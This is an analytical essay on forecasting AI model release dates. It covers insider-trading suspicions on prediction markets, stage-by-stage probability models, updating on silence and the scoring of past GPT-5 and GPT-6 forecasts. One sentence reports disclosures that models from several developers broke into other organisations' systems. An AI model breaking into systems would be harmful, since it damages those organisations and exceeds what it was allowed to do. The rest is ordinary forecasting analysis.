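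Bets on the release of GPT-5.2 also attracted suspicion. Drew, in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, found that in the week before the launch, four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. The Deep View, in *Prediction markets*, doubts that an insider would risk a job at such a valuable company for a few thousand dollars. The bettors may simply have believed an earlier press report that OpenAI planned to launch on 9 December.

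A case from outside AI shows that such patterns can mislead. In November 2026, researchers at Vanderbilt University flagged large, profitable election bets made shortly before opinion polls were published. The Block's *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (2026) found that the trader behind them had a long history of large, risky trades. The trader had also kept the bets until election day instead of selling when the polls moved the price. Rajiv Sethi, an economist at Barnard College who reviewed the findings, thought the trader was simply betting on who would win.

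Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that about 85% of the trades flagged by the detection tool Polysights won. How much evidence a flag provides depends on the price of the contract. If the flagged contracts cost 30 cents, an 85% win rate implies a likelihood ratio of about 13. If they cost 80 cents, the ratio is only 1.4, and the flag adds almost no information beyond the price.

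### The law and the platforms' rules

Prosecutors brought the Google case under the wire fraud law and under section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's Regulation 180.1, which prohibit fraud in derivatives trading. The wire fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the commodities charge up to 10. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* explains that, under the US government's theory, people who get valuable secret information through a position of trust may not trade on it for their own benefit. It had used much the same theory a month earlier against a soldier who made more than $400,000 by betting on a military operation, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*. He pleaded not guilty.

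Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the soldier's case, had already warned that the same theories could cover confidential corporate information. Mondaq's advice to review policies covers private as well as listed companies, so an AI developer's staff shouldn't assume they are safe because the company is private.

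A secret launch date seems to fit the theory, but the courts have not yet settled how far the theory reaches. National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* notes that the complaints stressed Google's commercial gain from controlling when its search list came out. This leaves open whether breaking a confidentiality policy would be enough without that commercial value. Developers also time their launches for commercial effect, which would help a prosecutor. It is also unclear whether US law covers a Swiss resident trading on a foreign market.

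Both platforms prohibit insider trading. Kalshi's Claude 5 rules exclude anyone who holds important non-public information, as well as employees of the organisation that verifies the result. Solflare's copy of the rules again names OpenAI as that organisation, so, read literally, the employee ban covers OpenAI's staff but not Anthropic's. Kalshi has enforced its rules over much smaller bets than Spagnuolo's. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi fined a video editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he traded about $4,000 on his employer's videos.

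Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Polymarket makes a similar claim about its public ledger and says it flagged Spagnuolo's account. But it has not explained why it didn't flag such a large position before the results came out (tportal, *Googleov inženjer optužen za malverzacije na Polymarketu oko Year-In-Search za 2025*). A US House committee is investigating how customers of both platforms could trade on non-public information.

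### Do insiders improve the price?

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets are a useful signal. An employee who knows that a model will launch on Thursday can profit by buying until the price is close to a dollar, and anyone who sees the price can then tell that a launch is likely. Other traders move the price faster by copying suspected insiders. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes two traders who bet $200,000 and $100,000 after spotting a suspicious wager on US military action in Iran.

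The objection to insider trading is that honest forecasters lose money to people who already know the answer. A 1985 model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom shows how this can drive them away. Suppose a launch by Friday has a 60% chance, one trader in five knows whether it will happen, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the launch is coming, the insiders' 20% of orders and half of the other 80% are to buy, which makes 60% in total. If it isn't, the insiders sell and only 40% of orders are to buy. A buy order therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and raises the probability to 69%, while a sell order lowers it to 50%.

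When some traders are insiders, anyone who offers to trade with everyone has to charge at least 69 cents for a Yes contract and pay no more than 50 cents for one, or they will lose money on average. Without insiders, they could buy and sell at 60 cents. A forecaster who has studied the launch carefully and believes the chance is 65% can't expect to profit by buying at 69 or selling at 50, so they have no reason to trade and the market price doesn't reflect their research.

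Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, argues that prices are robust to a small number of informed traders, according to tportal. That is more plausible for a large election market than for a small market on a model's release. Copying apparent insiders is also risky because someone could open a few new wallets, imitate an insider's trading pattern and sell to the people who follow.

Insiders probably make prices more accurate in the last days before a launch, when they know things that outside research can't reveal. They help much less months ahead, because the company itself may not know the date. The market then depends on forecasters who study schedules and training, and a reputation for insider trading may drive them away. Distant contracts already attract little money. In mid-May, Polymarket's Claude 5 contract for 30 September had about $18,000 of trading in total, compared with $416,000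 for the contract expiring in May. This may simply be because traders dislike tying up money for so long.

An unexplained jump in price a few days before a deadline deserves some weight, especially if the buyers paid a low price and no news report or leak accounts for it. The same jump two months before the deadline is more likely to come from a rumour, as it did for Claude 5.

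## How are these pieces combined into one forecast?

For a model that needs a new pretraining run, a forecaster can add up the stages:

release date = start of pretraining + pretraining + post-training and testing + gate delay

The forecaster includes "no release" as a possible outcome, with its own probability and no date. If the contract requires a particular name, the forecaster then multiplies the result by the chance that the developer uses that name.

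### A worked example

Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next generation in January 2027. Rojas notes that the company hasn't given a model name, a launch date or an exact start day, so the example below assumes 15 January and counts months from there. All the probabilities are illustrative round numbers, loosely in line with past models, and nobody at Anthropic has endorsed them.

| Input | Possible values |
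|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 months (30%), 4 months (40%), 6 months (30%) |
| Post-training and testing | 2 months (30%), 3 months (40%), 5 months (30%) |
| Safety gate | no delay (60%), 2 months' delay (25%), no public release (15%) |
| Expected name, if released | 70% |

If the lengths of the first two stages are independent, the chance of each combination is the product of its parts. Three months of pretraining followed by two months of later work has a chance of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and the model is ready in month 5. The nine combinations are:

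| | Later stages take 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining takes 3 months | month 5 (9%) | month 6 (12%) | month 8 (9%) |
| 4 months | month 6 (12%) | month 7 (16%) | month 9 (12%) |
| 6 months | month 8 (9%) | month 9 (12%) | month 11 (9%) |

The gate then releases 60% of these models at once and 25% of them two months later. If r(m) is the chance that the model is ready in month m, then

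P(release in month m) = 0.60 × r(m) + 0.25 × r(m − 2)

For month 8 that is 0.60 × 18% + 0.25 × 24% = 16.8%.

| Month | Date | Ready | Released in this month | Released by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 June 2027 | 9% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6 | 15 July | 24% | 14.4% | 20% |
| 7 | 15 August | 16% | 11.9% | 32% |
| 8 | 15 September | 18% | 16.8% | 48% |
| 9 | 15 October | 24% | 18.4% | 67% |
| 10 | 15 November | 0% | 4.5% | 71% |
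| 11 | 15 December | 9% | 11.4% | 83% |
| 12 | 15 January 2028 | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| 13 | 15 February | 0% | 2.3% | 85% |

The median comes just after month 8, in mid-September 2027. The dips in months 10 and 12 are artifacts of using whole months. The table slightly understates the chance of a very early launch because it has no releases before June, although the fastest stages at other developers (89 days and 30 days) would allow one in mid-May.

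Multiplying the release probabilities by a 70% chance that the model has the expected name lowers them from 83% to 58% for month 12 and from 67% to 47% for month 9. A contract that requires that name by mid-October should therefore cost less than 50 cents, even though the public will probably have the model by then.

### The planning fallacy

A simpler method is to add up the most likely length of each stage. That gives four months plus three months with no gate delay, or mid-August. But the table gives only a 32% chance of a release by then. Each stage is more likely than not to keep to this schedule, but all three do so only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 29% of the time. (The other two or three points come from a fast model that loses two months at the gate.)

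People make a similar mistake when planning their own work. The planning fallacy is the confident belief that a project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in a thesis that was nearly finished. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date of their best estimate. Just over half finished later than even the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

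The 55.5 days understates the problem because it leaves out four students who still hadn't handed in a thesis when the records stopped two semesters later. A forecaster who averages the delays of released models likewise leaves out the models that were cancelled.

The students' estimates were still informative, since those who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. A developer's schedule is probably informative too, even though the date is likely to slip. Multiplying the schedule by the students' ratio of 1.6 would be a mistake, because AI companies differ from psychology undergraduates and some of the companies' plans already include slack.

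Thinking about the past helps only to a limited extent. In a later experiment on a computer assignment, reminding students how late they usually finished did not make them less optimistic. When Buehler and colleagues made them work out how that history applied to the assignment, the average bias disappeared, but the typical error was as large as before, with some students now guessing too late instead of too early.

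Outsiders overestimated how long the assignment would take. The students doing it predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while students predicting someone else's finish time said 8.5. An outside forecaster who distrusts company schedules can easily overcorrect in the same way.

*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. Traders are paid for accuracy and a product team racing a rival is rewarded for speed, which is a reason to trust a market price over an executive's promise when both rest on the same public information.

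Splitting a job into parts may also help, according to a Colby College page, which gives some support to forecasting stage by stage. But the split only helps if the forecaster keeps a range for every part. *Planning Fallacy* goes further and recommends asking how long similar projects took while ignoring everything special about this one. That seems too strong for model releases, because it would mean ignoring this model's January start, which rules out nearly all of spring 2027.

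### Which input matters most

One way to measure how much each input affects the forecast is to fix it at a low and then a high value, leave the others unchanged, and see how far the median moves. The medians below are in months from 15 January, interpolated linearly between months.

| Input | Low value | High value | Median moves from | to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 months | 6 months | 7.0 | 10.0 |
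| Post-training and testing | 2 months | 5 months | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Start of pretraining | mid-January | mid-March | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Gate delay, if released | none | 2 months | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Probability of no release | 0% | 30% | 7.6 | 8.7 |

Pretraining and the later stages have the largest effect, each moving the median by three months. Their effects are equal only because the example gives them the same spread, from one month below the middle value to two months above it. The effect depends on how uncertain a stage's length is, not on its average. In practice the later stages are probably more uncertain, since they took about seven months for GPT-4 and possibly only one for GPT-5.5. Using one and seven months as the extremes would move the median from 6.0 to 12.0 months, so a forecaster with limited time should focus on finding out how post-training is going.

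The median is also a poor guide to the chance of a late release. Suppose the slowest pretraining run took nine months instead of six, which is close to Epoch AI's calculated limit of 8.6 months for a worthwhile run. The median would move by only about two weeks, but the chance of a release within a year would fall from 83% to 72%. Slow cases therefore deserve more attention than the typical one when a contract has a distant deadline.

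### Updating on silence

Suppose 15 October 2027 arrives and Anthropic hasn't released the model. Out of 100 imagined versions of the year, 67 had a release by then, 18 have one later, and 15 never do. The first 67 are now impossible. Of the 33 that remain, 15 have no release:

P(no release | nothing by month 9) = 0.15 / 0.33 ≈ 45%

The probability of still being unreleased in month 9 is 100% for a model that will never come out and 21% for one that will. The lack of a release by then therefore favours "never" by a likelihood ratio of about 4.7.

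The probability of no release rises slowly at first, from 19% after six months of silence to 29% after eight, then jumps to 45% after nine and 87% after eleven. The other 55% at nine months consists of about 48 points for a release in the next three months and 7 for a release in the month after that.

The 87% is too high because the inputs leave no way for the model to come out after month 13. If it is still unreleased by then, the calculation treats cancellation as certain. Moving five percentage points from "no delay" to an eight-month delay lowers the month 11 figure from 87% to 67%. The month 9 figure falls only from 45% to 40%, and the median moves by less than a week. A forecast that will be updated over time therefore needs some probability on very long delays from the start, even though this will make little apparent difference at first.

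Silence can also mean that pretraining started late. Outsiders can't see when it begins, and Anthropic may extend its postponement. It has a reason not to, since Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial in a race" among companies a few months apart, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. If there is a 30% chance that pretraining starts in mid-March instead, nine months of silence raises the probability of no release only to 34% and the probability of the late start to 47%.

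News about the stages of development also changes the probability of no release. If a reliable report says that pretraining took six months, a model still unreleased in month 9 isn't unusual, and the probability of no release is 26%. That probability is 67% if the report says three months. So a forecaster shouldn't update on elapsed time alone when information about the model's progress is available.

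Claude Opus 3.5 is an example of silence that meant no release. Anthropic had planned the model for 2024 but never released it. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that the words "later this year" had disappeared from Anthropic's page about the model. That edit was more informative than the missing launch, because a company that is only running late can leave a vague promise in place or replace it with another. The article also relays a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished the model and was using it to produce training data for Sonnet. If that is right, a forecaster who expected a launch because training had gone well would have been wrong.

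### Delays with a common cause

A slow pretraining run probably makes delays in later stages more likely, but the example treats them as independent. A disappointing base model needs more post-training, and a chip shortage slows every stage. According to Rojas, Anthropic is moving employees to safety work from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), so pretraining and post-training lose staff at the same time.

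A single decision to be more careful can also delay both training and release, as when Anthropic postponed training and paused releases. Common causes can shorten stages too. WPXI reports that METR's researchers think much of Anthropic's faster progress comes from AI doing some of the work, and AI can presumably help in every stage.

A delay in one stage can also shorten a later one. The employees who leave pretraining are improving the safeguards that will be checked at the gate, so a slower start could mean a shorter wait at the end. But overall, delays seem likely to occur together.

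The effect on the spread follows from the formula for the variance of a sum:

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 × Cov(A, B)

In the example, each stage has a variance of 1.41, so the variance of their combined length is 2.82 if they are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, so that a longer pretraining run always means longer later stages, the last term adds another 2.82 and doubles the variance to 5.64.

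An industry-wide pause is a different kind of common cause because it delays every company's models by the same amount. In the last column of the next table, the stages remain independent, and there is a 20% chance of a pause that delays the release by four months.

| | Independent stages | Stages in perfect step | 20% chance of a four-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by month 5 | 5% | 18% | 4% |
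| Released by month 9 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Released by month 12 | 83% | 78% | 76% |
| Median (months) | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Standard deviation, if released (months) | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Assuming that the stages tend to run fast or slow together makes both very early and very late releases more likely but doesn't change the median. The median is sensitive to small changes, because the chance of release has already reached 49.5% in month 7. The pause can only delay the release. It delays the median by less than three weeks, but it delays the date by which a release is 80% likely by about two months.

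A 20% chance of such a pause within the year is probably too high, though a shorter and less formal slowdown seems quite possible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' systems, so similar incidents could plausibly lead several developers to pause at once. The law that Amodei proposes could also delay every large American developer at once. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* explains that regulators could block internal use as well as training and release. But even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

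Common causes matter even more to someone with bets on several companies. Suppose a rival's model has the same schedule as this one. Each has a 45% chance of being unreleased in month 9, including the effect of a possible pause. If their release dates were independent, the chance that both would be unreleased then would be 21%, but it is 27% because a pause would delay both.

### Comparison with past intervals

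A forecaster who knew nothing about the stages could estimate the next Claude generation's release date from the gaps between earlier ones. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 4 in May 2025 and Fable 5, the first public Claude 5 model, in June 2026. The two gaps are 444 and 383 days, and adding their average to Fable 5's release date gives 28 July 2027.

The interval columns below use a rising hazard (k = 2) with that average gap, assume no new generation before 15 January 2027, and keep the 15% probability of no release. The third column also excludes dates before mid-June, the earliest release date in the stage forecast, and spreads their probability proportionally over later dates.

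| Released by | Stages | Intervals alone | Intervals, nothing before mid-June | Average of the stage forecast and the adjusted intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2027 | 5% | 29% | 0% | 3% |
| 15 July 2027 | 20% | 34% | 9% | 14% |
| 15 October 2027 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 15 January 2028 | 83% | 63% | 52% | 67% |

The forecast based on intervals alone gives a 29% probability to dates by which this model could hardly be ready. The adjusted version corrects that, but it is very spread out because two intervals are weak evidence of how regular a company's releases are. Its median is in early January 2028. The stage forecast puts 47% on the three months from mid-July to mid-October, which looks overconfident because its inputs are guesses.

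The adjustment is right only for a question about the model that Anthropic starts training in January, because a model called Claude 6 could be built on an older base.

### How to average two forecasts

The last column of the table averages the probabilities for each date, which gives a median of 16 October 2027. The stage forecast has its median on about 17 September 2027 and the adjusted interval forecast on about 5 January 2028. Averaging those two dates instead would give 11 November 2027, almost four weeks later.

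Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that averaging probabilities and averaging dates (the quantiles) give the same mean, but averaging dates always gives a narrower forecast. They see that as a possible advantage. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested quantile averaging on 49 studies of expert judgment and found that a standard test would reject it as statistically inaccurate in 28 of them. Averaging dates also has a practical problem here, because with a 15% chance of no release, neither forecast has a 90th-percentile date to average. Averaging probabilities handles this without special treatment.

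Averaging probabilities does make the result wider than its parts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, give the formula for the variance of the combined forecast:

σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

Here wᵢ is the weight on each forecast, μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation, and μ is the combined mean. If two equally weighted forecasts each have a standard deviation of two months and their means are four months apart, the combined variance is 4 + 4 = 8, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 months. This is too wide if both forecasts were well calibrated, but it may be about right if both were overconfident. A forecast built from three possible lengths per stage very likely is overconfident.

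Forecasts of the probability of no release also have to be combined when forecasters disagree. If one says 1% and another 10%, the plain average is 5.5%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 3.2%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average, which is surely correct if one of the two forecasters is right and we have no way to tell which.

When several people contribute, each should write down a forecast before the group talks. The Psychologist describes research by Buehler and two colleagues in which group discussion made time estimates more optimistic because people focused on their own and their teammates' skills.

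### Choosing the weights

In theory the better forecast should get more weight. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the weight on the first that minimises the expected squared error is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If stage forecasts typically miss by two months and interval forecasts by three, the stage forecast should get 9/13 of the weight, or 69%, when their errors are uncorrelated. It should get 86% when the correlation is 0.5 and all the weight when the correlation is two thirds. Nobody has enough resolved forecasts of both kinds to estimate the error sizes and correlation. But if the errors are uncorrelated, equal weights are nearly as accurate as the best weights, with a typical error of 1.8 months instead of 1.7.

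Wang and colleagues report that the simple average is hard to beat in practice, even for methods that should do better in theory. They recommend it particularly when data are scarce or the process is changing, and both are true here. They also warn that combining forecasts helps little when they all use the same information. A stage forecast based on the gaps between the company's own launches would nearly duplicate the interval forecast.

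The two forecasts start with equal weights, which should change as time passes without a release. The stage forecast gives a 33% chance of no release by 15 October, and the adjusted interval forecast gives 67%. If the model hasn't been released by then, the interval forecast's weight should rise from one half to two thirds, because it gave that outcome twice the probability. The probability of no release in the combined forecast rises to 30%, compared with 45% in the stage forecast alone, because the lack of a release now counts partly as evidence that the stage lengths were too short.

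Intervals should get most of the weight when a company can build the next release on an existing base, and when its history in that series is long and regular. OpenAI's next main release is the obvious example. Intervals should also get more weight when nobody knows whether pretraining has started, because a stage forecast must then cover many possible start dates and loses its main advantage.

The stage-based estimate deserves more weight when the model needs a new base and the start date is roughly known, or when something has happened that the launch history doesn't reflect, such as a postponed run or a new legal power to block releases. Its weight should also grow as the work advances. Once outside testers have a near-final model, the average gap between generations adds almost nothing to the forecast.

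Anthropic's next generation needs a new training run, whose starting month has been announced, and there are only two recent gaps between generations to compare it with, so giving the stages two thirds of the weight seems reasonable. With the illustrative inputs, the median release date is in early October 2027, with a 72% chance of a public release by mid-January 2028 and a 51% chance of one under the expected name.

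## How accurate have release-date forecasts been?

Nobody can score forecasts for Anthropic's next generation until 2027, but the questions on GPT-5 and GPT-6 have resolved, as have many contracts on smaller releases. Long before launch, forecasters missed both release dates by about six months or more, expecting GPT-5 too early and GPT-6 too late.

### GPT-5

*When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) opened on Metaculus on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. It drew 1,229 forecasters, and Metaculus gives their closing median as 14 August 2025, with quartiles of 30 July and 12 September. OpenAI launched the model on 7 August, so the crowd seems to have missed by only a week on a question open for almost two and a half years. Two smaller crowds were also close. lbiii's question about public availability closed with a median of 12 August, and forecasters in Metaculus' *When will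 GPT-4 be announced?* (2022) missed the launch by four days.

These figures overstate forecasters' accuracy, because a closing median is the last forecast before the answer is known. By August 2025, for example, forecasters had heard Altman promise GPT-5 for the summer. Yes-or-no questions can overstate it even more. The 393 people who answered Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) finished at 99.9%, but the site resolved the question the day after the launch, so some of them may already have known the answer.

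The closing forecast for GPT-5 was also less coherent than its median suggests. Its lower quartile, 30 July, was before the day OpenAI launched the model. Interpolating between the quartile and the median puts about 38% of the crowd's probability on dates that had already passed without a release, presumably because many people had not updated their forecasts. If we remove those dates and rescale the rest, the median moves to about 5 September, which would make the crowd's error four weeks rather than one.

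Earlier forecasts were much further out:

| Forecast made | Venue | Median date for GPT-5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Metaculus | 25 August 2024 | 347 days too early |
| September 2024 | Manifold | about 11 February 2025 | 177 days too early |
| July 2025 | Manifold | about 16 August 2025 | 9 days too late |
| At the close | Metaculus | 14 August 2025 | 7 days too late |

The first row comes from Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), which paired the date with an unrelated question about deepfakes in the news and closed to forecasts on 31 December 2023. Even the forecast's upper quartile, 10 February 2025, was 178 days before the launch.

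The second row interpolates between contracts with successive deadlines in Manifold's play-money market *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called*. Its 354 traders gave GPT-5 a 43% chance of release before February 2025 and 62% before March. All six contracts then listed settled No, with an average Brier score of 0.108. That matches the Metaculus community's average for questions of all kinds in 2021, so a forecast that was wrong by half a year can look respectable. The four contracts with the earliest deadlines, priced from 2% to 23%, pull the average down, while the March contract alone scores 0.38.

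Those traders may have been right that a big launch was coming. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in late February 2025, about two weeks after their median. Manifold's rules allowed a different name if OpenAI made clear that the model was the one everyone expected to be called GPT-5. But the market was still open in July, so GPT-4.5 did not count.

Forecasters did better when they only had to predict that GPT-5 would not be released soon. In April 2023 the price on Manifold fell after Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023). A month later, Frick (2023), in *INFER forecasters*, reported a 4% chance of release by the end of 2023 on the forecasting site that RAND now runs. That forecast and the site's final 2% both score below 0.002. Altman's statement and the gaps between past releases were enough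 to rule out 2023, but they still left a range of several years.

Metaculus also publishes a baseline score, which averages the crowd's performance over the whole life of a question. Zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over all the permitted dates, and a confident, correct forecast can score well over 100. The crowd scored 7.0 on GPT-5. For most of the time that the question was open, its forecast was therefore little better than an even spread. (It still did much better than the typical individual forecaster, with a peer score of 59.2, where zero is average.)

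### GPT-6

exmateriae's Metaculus question on GPT-6 had a median of 9 March 2027 in October 2025. By November, H559's page listed the same question with a median of 27 May 2027 and quartiles of 27 October 2026 and 16 November 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The crowd's median was 187 days too late in the first copy and 266 in the second, and the launch came before the lower quartile in both.

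The number of forecasters had risen from 16 to 17. In a group that small, one newcomer and a few revised forecasts can move the median by weeks, so the 79-day shift is probably weak evidence of what informed people had learned in between.

Forecasters expected GPT-5 too early and GPT-6 too late. At the end of 2023, the crowd's median implied a gap of 17 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the actual gap was 29 months. In late 2025, it implied a gap of 19 months, then 22, between GPT-5 and GPT-6, but the actual gap was 13 months. The forecast gaps were surprisingly similar, so forecasters seem to have had roughly the same idea of how long a generation takes in both cases.

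Averaging the gaps between OpenAI's past GPT releases would not have been reliably more accurate than the crowd's forecasts. At the end of 2023, the two gaps were 16 and 33 months, and their average put GPT-5 in late March 2025. That was a little over four months early, while the crowd's forecast was more than eleven months early. For GPT-6, the same method missed by about twice as much as the crowd's October 2025 forecast.

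### The price of a release before October

As GPT-6 got closer, the betting sites produced many more forecasts than Metaculus did. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* (2026) shows Polymarket's contract at 57 cents on 25 April, down about 20 cents in a week. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 that week, and traders may have taken the point release as a sign that GPT-6 was further off.

The price was also very rough. Traders had exchanged only $141 in 24 hours, and the best offers to buy and to sell were 22 cents apart. If 57 cents was the midpoint, buyers were offering 46 cents and sellers wanted 68. With a gap that wide, the price could stay at 57 cents even if no trader thought it was right.

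By June, the contract had attracted 202 traders and about $10,000 in total, according to Struct. A companion contract on release by 31 July stood at about 22 cents and later resolved No. Struct (2026) lists recent trades in it worth $2 and $6.61. In August, Orrery had the September contract at 43 cents, after it fell 13.5 cents in a day.

Hari found far more trading and even larger price swings on Kalshi, where a contract on GPT-6's release before 1 October had the same deadline. On 1 September, after OpenAI cleared Astra for release, buyers were offering 42 to 49 cents. The price reached 61 cents by 4 a.m. the next day. By 11 a.m., one trade had gone through at 17 cents and the highest bid was 19 cents, although contracts on Astra stayed at 93 cents or more. Traders were sure the model would launch but had briefly become convinced that OpenAI would not call it GPT-6.

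Shortly before 12:30 p.m. the price jumped to between 83 and 85 cents. Traders exchanged 22,795 contracts between noon and 1 p.m., while the number outstanding fell from about 86,000 to about 80,000. Much of the buying therefore came from people closing bets against GPT-6. By 3 p.m. the price was 87 to 89 cents.

Hari found no statement from OpenAI explaining the reversal. Somebody may have known the name, or a few large buyers may have guessed right and frightened the others into closing their positions. The price alone doesn't show which happened.

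### Scoring the market and the AI panel

The contract required public access, which Kalshi defines to include expensive subscriptions. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra reached Business customers and Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month, on 4 September. That was enough for the contract to resolve Yes, 26 days before the deadline. Subscribers on the $20 Plus plan also began to get Astra within days of its debut, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*.

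The table scores the successive forecasts for that outcome. The panel is Hari's group of AI models, which saw no prices.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Probability before 1 October | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Polymarket | 57% | 0.18 |
| August | Polymarket | 43% | 0.32 |
| 21 August | AI panel | 10% | 0.81 |
| 30 August | Kalshi | about 46% | 0.29 |
| 2 September, 11 a.m. | Kalshi | 19% | 0.66 |
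| 2 September, afternoon | AI panel | 32% | 0.46 |
| 2 September, 3 p.m. | Kalshi | 88% | 0.014 |

The market's score depends a good deal on when its price is taken. In the afternoon comparison, the market scored far better than the panel, 0.014 to 0.46. At eleven that morning, the panel would have scored better, if it had given the same 32% then. The five market prices have an average score of 0.29, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but the average is 0.20 without the brief low on the last morning.

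Nearly all of the panel's error came from the name, though it was also slower than the market to believe that the launch was imminent. It gave Astra an 83.5% chance of release before October, which scores 0.03, but only a 39% chance of being called GPT-6 if released. Multiplying the two gives about 33%, close to its actual forecast. If it had used the 89% that market prices implied for the name, it would have forecast 74% and scored 0.07.

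Brier scores also make this single result look more decisive than it is. The panel's score is 32 times the market's, but the market's probability for the actual outcome was only 2.75 times the panel's (88% against 32%). Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now think there is a 73% chance that the market is the right one. If OpenAI had called the same model GPT-5.7, the market would have scored 0.77 and the panel 0.10.

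Scoring the other contracts adds very little information, because one launch settled all four of Kalshi's GPT-6 deadlines, which ran from 16 September to the end of the year. Across the four, the market's average score is 0.011 and the panel's is 0.43.

The number of launches needed to tell which forecaster is better depends on how much they disagree. If the market's probabilities are right and the two always differ as widely as they did here, four or five independent launches would, on average, give odds of 20 to 1 in the market's favour. If their forecasts were 60% and 50%, it would take about 150 launches, or more than 23 years at OpenAI's average of 57 days between main releases.

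The two forecasters also had different information. The traders could use leaks, rumours and one another's bets, and some of them may have worked for OpenAI. If the lunchtime buyers knew the name, the market won because it had better information. That information would make the market's price more useful to an outsider, but the win wouldn't show that traders reason about launches better than AI models do.

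### AI models as forecasters

AI forecasting has been tested on a larger scale, though not on release dates. Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament with 843 participants, and its forecasts were significantly less accurate than the human crowd's median. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a much bigger test called CUSP, described in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. It turns 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions, and about a quarter of the events are in AI. The main results cover events after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Some questions ask whether a particular advance will happen by a given date, with altered versions of real results as the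 false cases. Six models answered between about 45% and 53% of these questions correctly, whereas answering No to all of them would have scored 57%.

The models were much better at identifying how an advance would come about than at predicting whether it would. GPT-5.4, the newest of the six, chose the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time but scored only 49% on whether advances would occur. A model can sensibly explain what a company is building, or why a safety test might delay it, and still give a poor probability. A panel like Hari's could have the same problem.

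On dates, every model's typical error was in the same direction:

| Model | Median error | Within 3 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5 months too late | 15% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 months too late | 11% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 26 months too late | 7% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4 months too late | 25% | 75% |

The date score in CUSP is e^(−0.1 × months of error), so a perfect forecast scores 1. The models averaged 0.481 on AI advances, equivalent to a constant error of about seven months. They averaged 0.198 in chemistry and 0.286 in medicine. AI events are apparently easier to date than most, or at least easier for these models.

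Part of the lateness probably comes from the design of the test. The date questions cover only advances that happened, the last of them in March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ends in August 2025, so every later event in the test fell within about seven months of that cutoff. Suppose the model reasonably forecast that each of a hundred possible advances would take a year. The test would include the few that arrived within seven months, making the forecasts look too late, and would leave out those that took three years or never happened. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect how they selected events.

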